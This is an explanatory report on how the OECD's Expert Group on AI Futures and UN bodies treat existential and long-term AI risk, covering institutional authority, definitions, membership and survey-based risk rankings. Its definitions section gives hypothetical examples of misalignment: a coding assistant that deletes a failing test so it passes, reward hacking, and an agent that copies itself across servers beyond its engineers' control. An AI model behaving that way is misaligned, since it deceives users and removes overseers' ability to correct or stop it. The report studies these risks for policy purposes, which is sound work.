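# The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures and the treatment of long-term and existential AI risk at the OECD and the United Nations

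## How the OECD and the United Nations work, and what counts as existential risk

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures is an informal panel of specialists that has advised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) since 2023 on where artificial intelligence (AI) may lead. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, based in Paris. The United Nations (UN), to which almost every state belongs, has set up its own expert bodies on AI. Some AI researchers claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even end human civilisation, while others reject this, and both organisations have had to deal with the claim. A headline saying that "the OECD" or "the UN" warns of such a catastrophe may be based on a text that every member government accepted or on one that no government has agreed to. Readers need some knowledge of how the two organisations work to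 tell which.

### The OECD

Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding treaty in December 1960 to promote growth, employment and trade. The membership has since risen to 38, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa are "key partners" rather than members, so their officials join policy discussions but have no seat on the body that makes decisions. Their absence from that body is a large gap for AI, because since mid-2019 China's output of AI research has been larger than that of the United States or that of the EU, according to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024).

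The OECD's decision-making body is its Council, on which each member country has an ambassador and the European Union has a representative. Under the founding treaty, *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), the Council normally acts by mutual agreement of all the members, so one government can block a text. If a government abstains instead, the text is adopted and applies to the other members. Governments that dislike a proposal usually abstain, according to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003), an article on tax law.

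The Council can adopt a recommendation or, more rarely, a decision. A decision binds every member that did not abstain, once that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. A recommendation has no legal force, but in its guide to its legal instruments, the OECD calls it a political commitment and expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. The OECD AI Principles, a set of standards for trustworthy AI from 2019, are a recommendation.

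Most of the work happens at lower levels, in more than 300 committees, working parties and similar bodies. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, serves them. It has more than 3,500 people, according to the OECD's *Organisational structure*. These economists, lawyers and scientists write the OECD's studies but do not make decisions for the member states. Under the Convention, they may not take instructions from any single government. But committees of national officials help to plan the analysis, review it and eventually declassify it, which is the OECD's word for clearing a document for publication.

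The OECD's description of the Expert Group sets out how its AI policy bodies were organised when the group began. The Council oversaw the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where national delegates sat. Under that committee, the Working Party on AI Governance was the official body for AI policy and gave direction to the AI Policy Observatory, a research unit in the Secretariat. Alongside these official bodies, a network of outside experts formed in 2020 advised the working party and the observatory "in an informal capacity". The Expert Group belongs to this network, and its conclusions do not commit any government.

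### The United Nations

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the United Nations Charter of 1945, the Assembly may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations on it, but it cannot order a government to do anything. Most texts need a simple majority of the members present and voting, while those on peace and security, membership or the budget need two thirds.

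The General Assembly has more power within the UN than over governments. It approves the budget, and it can set up new bodies and give them tasks through resolutions that bind no government. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) this way.

In practice, the Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, which means without a vote because no member objects. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations, puts the share at roughly 80%. WFUNA's *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2026), a manual from a federation of UN support groups, gives 72% for one recent session. If even one of the 193 members asks for a vote, there is no consensus. A government with reservations may still let a text pass and explain its doubts for the record.

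This habit affects what resolutions contain. A single delegation can block consensus by formally objecting, and many delegations use that power to extract concessions, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, from the same guide. The majority can lose patience, call a vote, win it and withdraw the concessions it had offered. Still, the sponsors of a draft have good reason to give up a sentence that a few governments dislike. If a consensus text on AI leaves out human extinction, the omission is therefore weak evidence of what governments believe. Most delegations may have thought the danger fanciful, or a handful may have refused to accept any mention of it and the others gave way to save the rest of the text.

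The Security Council is the UN body whose decisions on peace and security bind all member states, under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter. If it finds a threat to the peace, it may impose sanctions or resort to force. It has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five, but by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto. The companies that build the most capable AI are mostly American and Chinese, so a binding measure against them could pass only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

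The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general, who heads the UN Secretariat, on the Security Council's recommendation. The secretary-general cannot make rules for states and may not take instructions from any government. They may bring to the Security Council any matter they believe threatens international peace, and the United Nations expects them to speak for peace even at the risk of challenging member states. António Guterres, who took office in January 2017, can therefore call AI a danger to humanity without first asking any of the 193 member governments, but his saying so does not commit them to anything.

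### Who speaks through which text

The table runs from the texts that commit governments least to those that commit them most.

| Text | Who speaks through it | What it commits governments to |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | Unnamed participants in one discussion | Nothing |
| Working paper | Secretariat staff or outside authors | Nothing |
| Expert report | The members of a panel, as individuals | Nothing, even if governments asked for it |
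| Secretary-general's speech | The holder of the office | Nothing, though it can put a matter on the agenda |
| OECD recommendation | OECD members that did not abstain, and any other states that adhere | A political promise to try |
| General Assembly resolution | All UN members if it passed by consensus, otherwise the majority | No legal duty in general, but it can create UN bodies and direct UN money |
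| Treaty | The states that have joined it | Legal obligations |

The Expert Group meets under the Chatham House Rule unless its members agree otherwise. The rule lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The OECD also planned to publish the group's meeting summaries without attribution, so readers would not be able to tell whether a worry came from one person or from twenty. The official status of working papers is less clear. They usually carry a notice that their views are not necessarily the official views of member countries, but a committee of national officials may have read and cleared the draft. In that case, governments have tolerated the text without endorsing it.

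The order of the OECD recommendation and the Assembly resolution is debatable. The resolution ranks higher here because 193 states have a say in it. Judged by follow-up, the recommendation might well rank higher, since according to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* it obliges members at least to examine whether the measures suit them. A binding Security Council decision would rank alongside a treaty. It goes further in one respect, because it can bind a state that had no part in making it, while a treaty binds only the states that choose to join.

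Authority in this sense depends on how many governments have committed themselves to a text and how firmly, and has little to do with the text's accuracy. A resolution may commit 193 governments to a sentence with almost no content, while no government need be committed to an expert report containing the best evidence available. Authority and accuracy are even in some tension, because the more governments a text needs behind it, the more people have the chance to remove a sentence.

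### Existential, catastrophic, long-term and speculative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover. The distinction depends more on recovery than on the number of deaths. For example, if terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed a million people, the attack would be among the worst crimes in history. It would be catastrophic but not existential, because it would kill about one person in 8,000, and governments, farms and universities would carry on. If the attack set off something larger, such as a nuclear war, one would have to classify the war separately.

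A tyranny, by contrast, could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. A world government might use AI to watch everyone and to do the work of police and soldiers, so that no mutiny, disputed succession or foreign rival could bring it down. If it lasted for ever, humanity would lose most of what it could otherwise have become, and the definition of existential risk covers that loss. But it is hard to establish that a regime is permanent. Empires that looked unshakeable have fallen, and nobody living in the first century of such a regime could confirm that it would not, so whether to call it existential or merely catastrophic depends on a forecast.

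A long-term risk is one that people expect mainly from AI systems more capable than those in use when the text describing it was written. The term does not indicate how severe the risk is. For example, if future systems took over most office work within a decade, millions of people could lose their livelihoods, and governments would have to find new ways to support them. Such mass unemployment would be a serious harm, but it need not be catastrophic or existential, because societies can respond with taxes, benefits and new kinds of work. The label also goes out of date, since a risk that an author called long-term in 2023 may by 2026 concern a product that anyone can buy.

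A speculative risk is one that people argue for from theory, trends or early signs, with no record of past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been so many, but they have no such record for a takeover by AI. People often use "speculative" as a dismissal, but here it describes only the kind of evidence, and a speculative risk may be large or small, near or distant. Human extinction from any cause is speculative in this sense because it has never happened. The complaint that extinction from AI is "speculative" is therefore correct, but it doesn't settle much, because the case for the risk depends on how good the theory and early signs are.

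Not every UN publication uses these meanings. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, defines existential risk in AI as the potential for severe damage to human well-being on a global scale. Its first example, an irreversible loss of human control, fits the stricter sense, but the definition does not require that recovery be impossible. A severe enough pandemic would meet it even if the world recovered within five years. People who seem to disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk may only mean different things by the term.

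### AGI, misalignment and loss of control

Much of the argument about existential risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or greater intelligence across a broad range of tasks. Experts disagree about how to define AGI and whether the idea is coherent. According to the ITU, the usual definition covers the full range of cognitive tasks, while the definition in the OECD's 2024 chapter requires only a broad spectrum of contexts. A system that outdid professional mathematicians, lawyers and programmers but could not plan the work on a building site would arguably meet the OECD's definition but not the usual one.

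The OECD's publications also differ on how much attention AGI deserves. The OECD's description of the Expert Group reports a broad consensus among experts that the possibility of AGI calls for planning and that its risks need to be reduced well before anyone builds it. The OECD's 2024 chapter gives more space to skeptics and reports that many experts think "speculative notions of AGI" draw attention away from the benefits and harms of existing and near-term systems. Neither text is a Council decision or recommendation, so neither represents a commitment by the 38 member governments.

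Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a user asks a programming assistant to make a failing test pass, and the assistant deletes the test. A human colleague would have understood the instruction, but the system pursued a slightly different goal. In this case the user notices and restores the file, but some experts argue that the same kind of mismatch in an AGI could end with humans losing control of it.

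Loss of control, as the Scientific Panel defined it in 2026, means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts autonomously. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but a system can be misaligned and still under control. The programming assistant was misaligned, yet its user could switch it off at any moment. Loss of control also doesn't require AGI. An AI agent that copied itself from server to server faster than engineers could delete it would be out of control even if it were good at little else. The harm might be limited to a week of high costs for the servers' owners. The agent would pose an existential risk only if it could do vastly more damage, from which people could never recover.

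## The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures: origin, mandate and members

The Expert Group began with a smaller and narrower closed workshop on future risks from AI. Two units of the OECD Secretariat held it with eleven outside experts on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The units were the AI Unit, which runs the AI Policy Observatory, and the Strategic Foresight Unit, which tests present policy against several plausible futures rather than trying to predict one. The workshop was part of an OECD-wide initiative called "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks".

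### The workshop of October 2022

Four of the eleven worked at companies building the most advanced AI: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah of DeepMind; and Jade Leung of OpenAI. Three came from institutes known for their work on existential risk, namely the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The others were an engineering professor from Carnegie Mellon and staff of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Longview Philanthropy and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Nine OECD officials also attended.

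According to the OECD's summary, the participants agreed that future AI could produce "critical risks, including potential existential risks", and that governments should pay attention to them. They thought that both general systems and narrow ones, built for a limited range of tasks, could pose such risks. They wanted governments to act early because they expected many of the risks to grow gradually as AI became more capable and more widely used.

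This agreement is less informative than it looks, because the summary contains no definition of "existential" and no account of how extinction or permanent ruin would come about. The experts listed seven worrying developments:

- AI in weapons, especially cyber weapons
- mass persuasion and manipulation
- job losses
- unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, such as nuclear plants
- governments and companies using AI to erode people's autonomy
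- overreliance on AI
- AI-generated text lowering the quality of data online

At least two of these could plausibly start an existential catastrophe. A cyber weapon might help set off a nuclear war, and mass manipulation might help make a tyranny permanent. Bad machine translations on the internet are much less serious. The list omits loss of control, which many researchers on existential risk fear most, but the experts discussed problems that could lead to it elsewhere in the workshop. They noted that nobody had a robust method for aligning AI systems with their users' goals, and that existing systems already showed small versions of the problem. One was "reward hacking", in which a system collects its reward by exploiting a mistake in how its developers defined success.

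They were more specific about the technology. They agreed that an important milestone on the way to AGI would come when developers combined large models with reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and the resulting systems began to act directly on the world, for example through the internet. Such a system might edit and analyse documents and send the results to the right people. At the Expert Group's seventh meeting, in March 2025, an Anthropic employee demonstrated something very close to this. According to the OECD (2025), the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model analysed legislation, suggested policies and drafted emails of the kind that congressional staff write. The experts at the workshop had correctly identified this development less than two and a half years earlier. This suggests that they understood the technology well, but it is much weaker support for their view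 of existential risk, because they could predict what AI systems would do without knowing whether people would lose control of them.

A note under the attendance list describes the workshop as "an initial scoping discussion" among experts focused on long-term risks, with broader input to follow. People who choose to work on a danger probably rated it highly to begin with, although they have probably also thought about it longest. Their agreement shows that some people inside the leading AI companies took existential risk seriously in 2022, but not what AI researchers in general believed. One of the experts' closing points was that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are".

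### Co-chairs and members

The OECD returned to the subject in public in March 2023, with a panel at a conference on AI and work. The speakers discussed the possible arrival of AGI and named the main risks of the next ten years, which the OECD's *AI Foresight* lists as opaque systems, public misunderstanding of AI, misalignment, a race among companies and governments, growing inequality, and failures that spread through connected AI systems. The list does not include existential risk. Shortly after the conference, the OECD announced three co-chairs for a standing group.

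Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In his keynote at the March conference, he warned against deploying machines on a global scale when nobody understands how they work inside or can predict what they will be able to do. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Michael Schönstein headed strategic foresight at the German labour ministry, which supported the OECD's programme on AI and work, and later moved to the Federal Chancellery.

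The Expert Group first met on 13 July 2023. It had 54 members from at least 21 countries, and about a third of them were women. The co-chairs had spent several months recruiting the members with the two OECD units. They looked for variety in gender, geography, profession and, as they wrote in their OECD announcement, "positions on current debates in the AI community". Some members were officials of the British, German, Israeli and Japanese governments or of the European Commission, but they joined only as advisers.

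Seven of the eleven outside experts from the 2022 workshop came to the first meeting, where they were among about 50 outsiders. A few of the newcomers were also prominent in the debate on existential risk, such as the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. But the group also included staff from Microsoft, Meta and Sony, and from the AI Now Institute and Access Now, which work mainly on the harms of existing technology.

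The OECD had therefore kept its promise to seek broader input, and the wider group was not unanimous as the 2022 experts had been. The OECD's summary of the first meeting lists AGI and existential risk among the points on which members diverged. One participant proposed that the group try to narrow the gap in opinion on how likely existential risks are. The change is consistent with the suspicion that the 2022 agreement was partly due to who was invited, but does not prove it, since the wider group answered a somewhat different question. In 2022 the experts agreed that existential risks were possible and deserved attention. The disagreement in 2023 was also about how much attention to give them relative to more immediate harms.

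The membership also had a geographical weakness. Some members warned that the OECD might become a "standard maker" and developing countries "standard takers", even though those countries might prefer other ways of governing AI. The co-chairs had acknowledged possible gaps in the membership and promised to address them.

### What the concept note includes and leaves out

Under its mandate, a two-page concept note, the group is to provide insights on milestones in AI development, benefits and risks in the medium to long term, policies to shape plausible futures, the direction of present-day systems such as generative AI, and best practices in AI safety. The note includes a paragraph on AGI but does not contain the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophe".

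The risks the OECD names in the note are bias, discrimination, surveillance, lack of accountability, untrustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, job displacement and mass manipulation. The last three were also on the experts' 2022 list. The note omits AI in weapons, which came first on that list, but mentions the misuse of advanced AI in general terms.

The concept note is less explicit than the 2022 summary about what might go wrong. A government adviser who read only the note would learn that many experts worry about keeping increasingly general systems safe and aligned with human values, but not that some of these experts think the worst outcome is the end of humanity. That omission could affect how much money or time a government gives to the problem, because a ministry may reasonably prepare differently for extinction than for job losses.

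The 2023 note also ties preparation for the distant future more closely to AGI. The 2022 participants thought that even narrow systems could pose existential risks, but the note's call to reduce risks well in advance appears in its paragraph on AGI. Readers who regard AGI as a confused idea can therefore skip that call, although their objection doesn't apply to the earlier claim about narrow systems.

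On the other hand, the 2022 workshop was a single discussion, whereas the concept note gave a standing group the task of considering AGI, with several publications planned. The note also covered benefits as well as risks, which made room for members who expected AI to speed up science or improve schools and had little interest in a group devoted to catastrophe. In the paragraph on AGI, the OECD makes the strong claim that there is a broad consensus in favour of planning for AGI, but the note includes no survey or other evidence for this. The divergence at the first meeting suggests that the consensus was thin, though it doesn't contradict the claim outright, because someone can favour planning for AGI and still want to spend most of the available time on bias.

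The two documents also had different purposes. The 2022 text summarises what people said at a workshop, while the 2023 text describes a job and need not list every opinion that led to it. The co-chairs' announcement, written the day before the first meeting, is more direct than the concept note. They wrote that expert opinion on AI's future ranged "from a golden age of humanity to an extinction-level risk", and their table of possible risks includes an inability to control superhuman intelligence. The OECD published the announcement on its website, with a disclaimer that the opinions are solely those of the authors. The idea of extinction therefore still appeared publicly in July 2023, but in a signed article rather than in the mandate.

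National officials had some influence over the group's direction before it met, because the OECD used feedback from the Working Party on AI Governance to develop the vision it presented to members. The summary of the first meeting gives no details of that feedback, so it does not show whether any government objected to the word "existential".

### How the group works and what it cannot do

The group was to meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, usually online. If all 54 members had attended and shared the time equally, each could have spoken for 100 seconds. Members therefore did much of their work between meetings, by answering questionnaires and commenting on drafts. OECD staff and the co-chairs proposed the topics.

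The group met less often than planned. It held seven meetings in the 20 months to March 2025, while the planned schedule called for at least eleven. The OECD ran the second meeting twice, on 18 and 20 September 2023, to suit different time zones. The third was a scenario exercise, and the OECD departed from its usual anonymity by publishing a recording and a summary with names. The OECD's index of meetings contains no summary of the fourth.

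The outputs planned in the concept note were meeting summaries, a review of existing research and expert opinion, a report for the OECD's programme on AI and work, and a final report with policy recommendations. The closest thing to that final report is the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), which draws on a survey of the group's members.

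The members did not have final say over the report. In June 2024 they received a draft for comment. The Secretariat was to incorporate their comments and send the text to the Working Party for review before publication. One advantage of this process is that officials who have read a report carefully are more likely to use it. It also means that experts cannot publish an unwelcome conclusion in the OECD's name on their own authority. They can still publish it elsewhere, as several of them do professionally.

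At the group's fifth meeting, in June 2024, a member asked for more attention to national security. According to the OECD's summary, the Secretariat replied that defence lies outside the OECD's remit, so the options for policy recommendations were limited. This leaves a large gap in any study of the worst futures. The group could describe a war that began with an AI-guided cyberattack, for example, but it would have little scope to recommend limits on the military systems involved.

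The group also struggled to decide how to record disagreement. At the first meeting, members agreed that they would rather respect differences than force a moderate consensus. In September 2023 some suggested the "Oxford Process", in which scholars debate a controversy until they all accept one description of it as fair. The OECD responded by promising to show members drafts of future publications so they could check how it had described their debates. Yet in November 2024 participants were still asking for a clear procedure. One suggested collecting everyone's opinion and publishing the spread of answers, which would give readers more information than the meeting summaries' references to "some experts" and "several members".

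The public played a smaller part than the co-chairs had hoped. Their announcement promised the public "a virtual seat at the table" through consultations and open discussions. In 2024 the co-chairs and the Secretariat consulted the public on thresholds for advanced AI, meaning levels of risk, capability or computing power above which stricter rules would apply. The consultation drew 45 participants, compared with 166 in a parallel survey of the OECD's own network of AI experts (OECD, 2025).

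### Growth, merger and smaller groups

By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members. By November it had 70, according to *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land. Growth brought in more points of view but made the meetings less useful for discussion. In June, several members said it was hard for everyone to contribute properly and proposed smaller groups on particular topics.

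They also worried about repeating other people's work, since more countries were setting up AI safety institutes. Rossi described the plan for the second year as "narrow, deep, and unique". The co-chairs suggested, among other things, a study of the sides of the debate over loss of control, to help policymakers understand why experts disagree. They also proposed keeping formal OECD publications for subjects on which the experts agreed and the full support of member governments would add most, and using blog posts or working papers for more exploratory ideas. Blog posts and working papers would let the group publish faster on disputed risks, but would have less official weight.

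In July 2024, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which had been a separate group of governments with its own experts, merged with the OECD's AI work. The combined body uses the GPAI name and follows the OECD AI Principles, and its member countries take part "on equal footing", as GPAI (2026) put it after a ministerial meeting. The merger meant that more governments looked at the Expert Group's plans. The group held its sixth meeting on 14 November 2024, straight after a GPAI plenary. At that meeting, the head of GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo presented proposals for 2025 on agentic AI, on "red lines" that AI in high-risk industries should not cross, and on building safety into AI from the start. GPAI's member governments were reviewing the same proposals at the time.

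The merger partly addressed the worry about standard makers and standard takers. Brazil and India are not OECD members, but their delegations later commented on an OECD paper about the future of AI that the Expert Group also reviewed. China, the most important country missing from the OECD's discussions of AI, remained absent because it is not a member of GPAI.

At the November meeting, participants broadly agreed that the group should concentrate on its strength, building scenarios. They wanted to study first how AI's capabilities might develop and then how it might affect particular sectors, such as healthcare and education. At the seventh meeting, in March 2025, the co-chairs launched two "deep dives" led by smaller groups, one to develop scenarios for AI capabilities and the other on agentic AI, a loose term for systems that use tools and act on their own for extended periods.

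The project on agentic AI had the modest aims of reviewing existing definitions and finding examples of such systems in use. One expert doubted that the category was coherent. Others asked whether users or developers should be liable when an AI system disregards instructions. Neither of the two projects was the study of the debate over loss of control that the co-chairs had suggested nine months earlier. Both are relevant to that debate, since people are more likely to lose control of a system that is very capable and acts independently. But a government that wanted to know why experts disagree about loss of control would have had to piece the answer together from work on other questions.

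### The group since March 2025

The Expert Group's members remained active for some time after the seventh meeting. In the acknowledgements of *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) thank the group for its comments, and they report that they refined their scenarios in response. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the paper for the Strategic Foresight Unit, had attended the 2022 workshop as an outside expert from Longview Philanthropy. The paper presents the group's review as a check on its interviews with nine technical experts against a broader range of opinion. The check was only partly independent, because the nine included Russell, who co-chairs the group, and Bengio, who attended its first meeting.

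According to the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does*, the Expert Group on Agentic AI developed the organisation's report on the subject. This group probably grew out of the smaller one that Rossi introduced in March 2025, though the OECD does not explain the connection. The work now had a larger audience. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the draft, and GPAI discussed it at a plenary in November 2025.

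When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, their priorities included agentic AI, data on computing power and investment, a policy toolkit, and AI in agriculture. The published statement mentions neither the Expert Group nor long-term risk. This is weak evidence that governments had lost interest, because a short list of current projects leaves out a lot.

It is unclear whether the Expert Group still meets. In January 2026, the last meeting listed in the OECD's index of the group's meetings was from March 2025. The group's page was still online in February 2026. There is no known record of an eighth meeting since then, or of an announcement that the OECD has closed the group. The group's latest recorded activity is its review of the scenarios paper, published in February 2026.

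## Priority: how the OECD ranked future AI risks

The Expert Group's largest project was to work out which of AI's possible effects governments should attend to first. It started in August 2023, a month after the group's first meeting, when the OECD sent members a long questionnaire. The answers informed the scenarios that the group discussed that November, a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook 2024*, and a November 2024 paper on future risks, benefits and policies. In this work, a risk has high priority if experts think it is important for governments to focus on it. A grave risk can therefore drop down the list, or off it, for reasons that have little to do with its severity.

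### The 2023 survey

Secretariat staff drafted the questionnaire items from their own research, earlier discussions and members' suggestions, and the members then checked them. The final questionnaire had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions, such as new liability rules. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and again for actionability. A complete response required 262 scores, and some members complained about the length.

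The OECD asked members how important it was "that governments focus on this item", taking into account both the magnitude of the effects and their probability. A score of 4 meant a somewhat important issue, 6 an important issue but not one of the most important, and 8 one of the most important for governments and the international community. A 10 meant the single most important issue, so a member who took the scale literally could give that score only once.

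Each score combines magnitude and probability, so readers can't work out either one from it. One member might give an 8 to mass job losses, which they consider almost certain and fairly bad. Another might give an 8 to human extinction, which they consider very unlikely but as bad as anything could be. The OECD also let members decide how to weigh the two factors. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and multiplies it by eight billion lives gets eight million expected deaths, and will probably score the risk near the top. A colleague may accept the same probability but think governments should ignore such remote possibilities, and give it a 2. Their scores would suggest that they disagree about AI, when they actually disagree about how to treat small probabilities.

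Actionability meant the ability of "a group of like-minded countries" to reduce a risk, secure a benefit or put a solution in place over the next 10 to 20 years. A 0 meant that governments had no meaningful way to act, even together. A 5 meant that they could have some effect, but success might be partial or uncertain, or require unusually large resources or a high level of global collaboration. A 10 meant that like-minded governments could almost certainly deal with the item almost entirely by themselves.

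This definition lowers the score of any risk that friendly governments cannot handle alone. A risk that could only be reduced through an agreement between the United States and China, for instance, would be unlikely to score much above 5. But the OECD also told members to assume that political will exists, so a strict treaty that no parliament would ratify could still score well.

The OECD measured disagreement by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If ten experts all give a risk 7 for importance, the mean is 7 and the variance is 0. Now suppose that five of them give it 4 (only somewhat important) and the other five give it 10 (the most important issue in the world). The mean is still 7, so an official who saw only the mean would miss the disagreement. But every score is now 3 points from the mean, so the variance is 3 squared, or 9. The highest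 possible variance on this scale is 25, when half the experts choose 0 and half choose 10.

The two scores placed each item in one of four quadrants, three of which the OECD later renamed.

| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | "Dedicated attention needed", later "heightened attention needed" | "Low-hanging fruit", later "policy opportunities" |
| **Low importance** | "Not worth it", later "not high priority" | "Nice to haves" |

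When the group discussed early results in September 2023, members pointed out that a low actionability score means only that something is hard to do, not that it deserves little attention. The Secretariat promised to make this clear in its publications. It left the scores out of the meeting summary because answers were still arriving.

Several members also doubted some of the answers, because they thought people had favoured what they already understood. Items about AI "safety", for example, had scored well, and safety is an easy idea to grasp. This might also explain why risks had scored somewhat higher than benefits, since it is easier to imagine a known technology going wrong than an invention nobody has made. If so, the bias could have affected the scores for existential risk in either direction, because safety is a familiar idea but the end of humanity is far outside anyone's experience.

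Another complaint was that the questionnaire covered the impact of AI much more than the speed of change, which matters a great deal for some risks. If AI systems took forty years to take over office work, schools and pension funds could adjust, but the same change in four years might overwhelm them. Members who expected different speeds could therefore score the same risk very differently, and the OECD would record their disagreement about speed as one about importance.

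### What the first scenarios left out

The OECD's foresight staff wanted to use the survey to write scenarios for the group's next meeting. Hamish Hobbs, who presented their plan at the September meeting, said they had taken the top 20% of items by importance and kept those that were also in the top half for actionability.

In a hypothetical example, the experts give "humans lose control of a highly autonomous AI system" 9 for importance and 3 for actionability, because they think it is very serious but know of no reliable remedy. They give "companies do not reveal how they tested their models" 8 for importance and 7 for actionability, because a disclosure law would mostly solve it. Both risks are in the top fifth for importance, but only the second passes the test for actionability. The scenarios would therefore cover poor disclosure and leave out loss of control, which the experts rated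 more important.

The choice made sense because the staff planned to use the scenarios to identify policies that would make good futures more likely and bad ones less likely. A danger that no policy can affect is of little use for that. But a risk may be hard to act on because nobody has yet funded the research that would make it easier. The actionability scale partly allowed for this, since members were to look 10 to 20 years ahead and consider future technical ability. They could not account for results that nobody foresaw, though, and these are a large part of what research on a new technology produces.

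The staff ended up with six undesirable futures:

- nobody governs high-risk models and applications
- there are no technical tools for safe and ethical AI
- malicious actors often misuse AI
- international competition causes a race to the bottom on safety and ethics, and prevents agreement on shared rules
- the benefits go to a select few
- AI concentrates power in harmful ways

This list does not include loss of control or extinction by name. The closest item is the lack of technical tools, because a developer without them might be unable to control a powerful system. The list does include the race to the bottom, which rival powers would have to co-operate to stop, so the emphasis on like-minded countries had not excluded every problem that needs wider agreement.

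Loss of control may well have failed the first test, on importance, rather than the second, on how hard a risk is to act on. The OECD's 2024 chapter reports that some members rated it one of the most important risks of AI and others rated it one of the least important. The chapter gives no figures for this split, but an example shows how it could lower the mean. If half the members gave the risk 9 and half gave it 1, the mean would be 5 and the variance 16. A mean of 5 falls between "somewhat important" and "important, but not among the most important". No member would hold that opinion, and the risk would fall well short of the top fifth.

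Ranking risks by their average rating therefore favours those that nearly all the experts consider fairly serious over those that only half consider extremely serious. Governments often want this, because a measure with broad support is easier to defend, but it is a poor way to look for catastrophes. If half of a group of specialists say a bridge is about to collapse and half say it is fine, the sensible response is to find out who is right before another train crosses, rather than to average their opinions.

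### The ten priority risks of November 2024

By June 2024 the list had shrunk slightly, to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. The OECD had planned two reports on the results but published a single paper on 14 November 2024, the day of the group's sixth meeting. According to the OECD's summary of the June meeting, this paper was to cover the ten most important items in each category. The summary does not mention actionability as a criterion, so a risk that was important but hard to act on could now be included again.

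The table follows the OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, a summary of the paper for general readers.

| Risk | Example | Worst outcome mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated cyber threats | Convincing scam messages, finding weak points in energy grids | Compromised national security and disrupted infrastructure |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Deepfakes in political campaigns | Divided and unstable societies |
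| Competitive race dynamics | Companies and countries putting speed before safety | Spread of unsafe AI |
| Misaligned objectives | A CV-screening system that repeats past discrimination | "Possible catastrophic consequences" |
| Excessive power concentration | A few companies dominating research and computing power | Surveillance, subjugation or authoritarian rule |
| Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Wrong diagnoses, traffic accidents, failing water supply | Loss of life, collapse of financial markets |
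| Invasive surveillance | Tracking people by facial recognition | Authoritarian misuse |
| Governments unable to keep up | Rules that lag behind the technology | Critical safety and ethical issues left open |
| Opacity | "Black box" systems whose decisions are hard to explain | Harmful behaviour that nobody can identify or correct |
| Worsening inequality | Rich countries and people getting AI first | A wider gap between the global rich and poor |

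Misalignment is listed fourth in the summary, which does not indicate whether the order follows the scores, so the position may mean nothing. The example is a system that reviews job applications and repeats the discrimination in the past hiring decisions it learned from. This is a real case of misalignment, because the employer wanted good staff and the system selected applicants who resembled earlier staff. People also know how to handle this harm, since a rejected applicant can sue and the employer can switch the system off.

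According to the summary, misalignment could do more harm as AI gains autonomy and spreads through society, "including possible catastrophic consequences". The summary does not explain what the catastrophe would be or how problems such as biased hiring could lead to it. It does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "loss of control". A reader would probably understand why recruitment software is a concern, but not why some members of the group thought misalignment might end civilisation.

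The entry on concentrated power is more detailed than the one on misalignment. According to the summary, some experts argue that people who control key AI systems could use them to gain political power, which might make widespread surveillance, subjugation or authoritarianism easier. The OECD does not suggest that such a regime would be permanent, as it would have to be to count as an existential catastrophe. Still, a reader could work out from this entry, unlike the one on misalignment, how AI might ruin humanity's prospects.

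The summary also describes the ten risks as "present today", which is surprising for a paper about potential future risks. Biased hiring software, deepfakes and AI-assisted scams were certainly present in 2024, but most of the worst outcomes in the right-hand column were not. The description may have won the paper some readers, because a minister is more likely to act on a problem that already exists. But it also makes the long-term part of each risk, which the Expert Group existed to study, seem like an afterthought to the part that other OECD groups already covered.

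The official abstract is even shorter. Its examples of the ten risks are cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and inequality and poverty. It keeps the order of the longer summary but omits the third and fourth risks listed there, the race and misalignment. An abstract has to leave something out, and this one does mention investment in AI safety among the policies. But many busy officials read only the abstract, and people who fear a loss of control usually put these two risks first.

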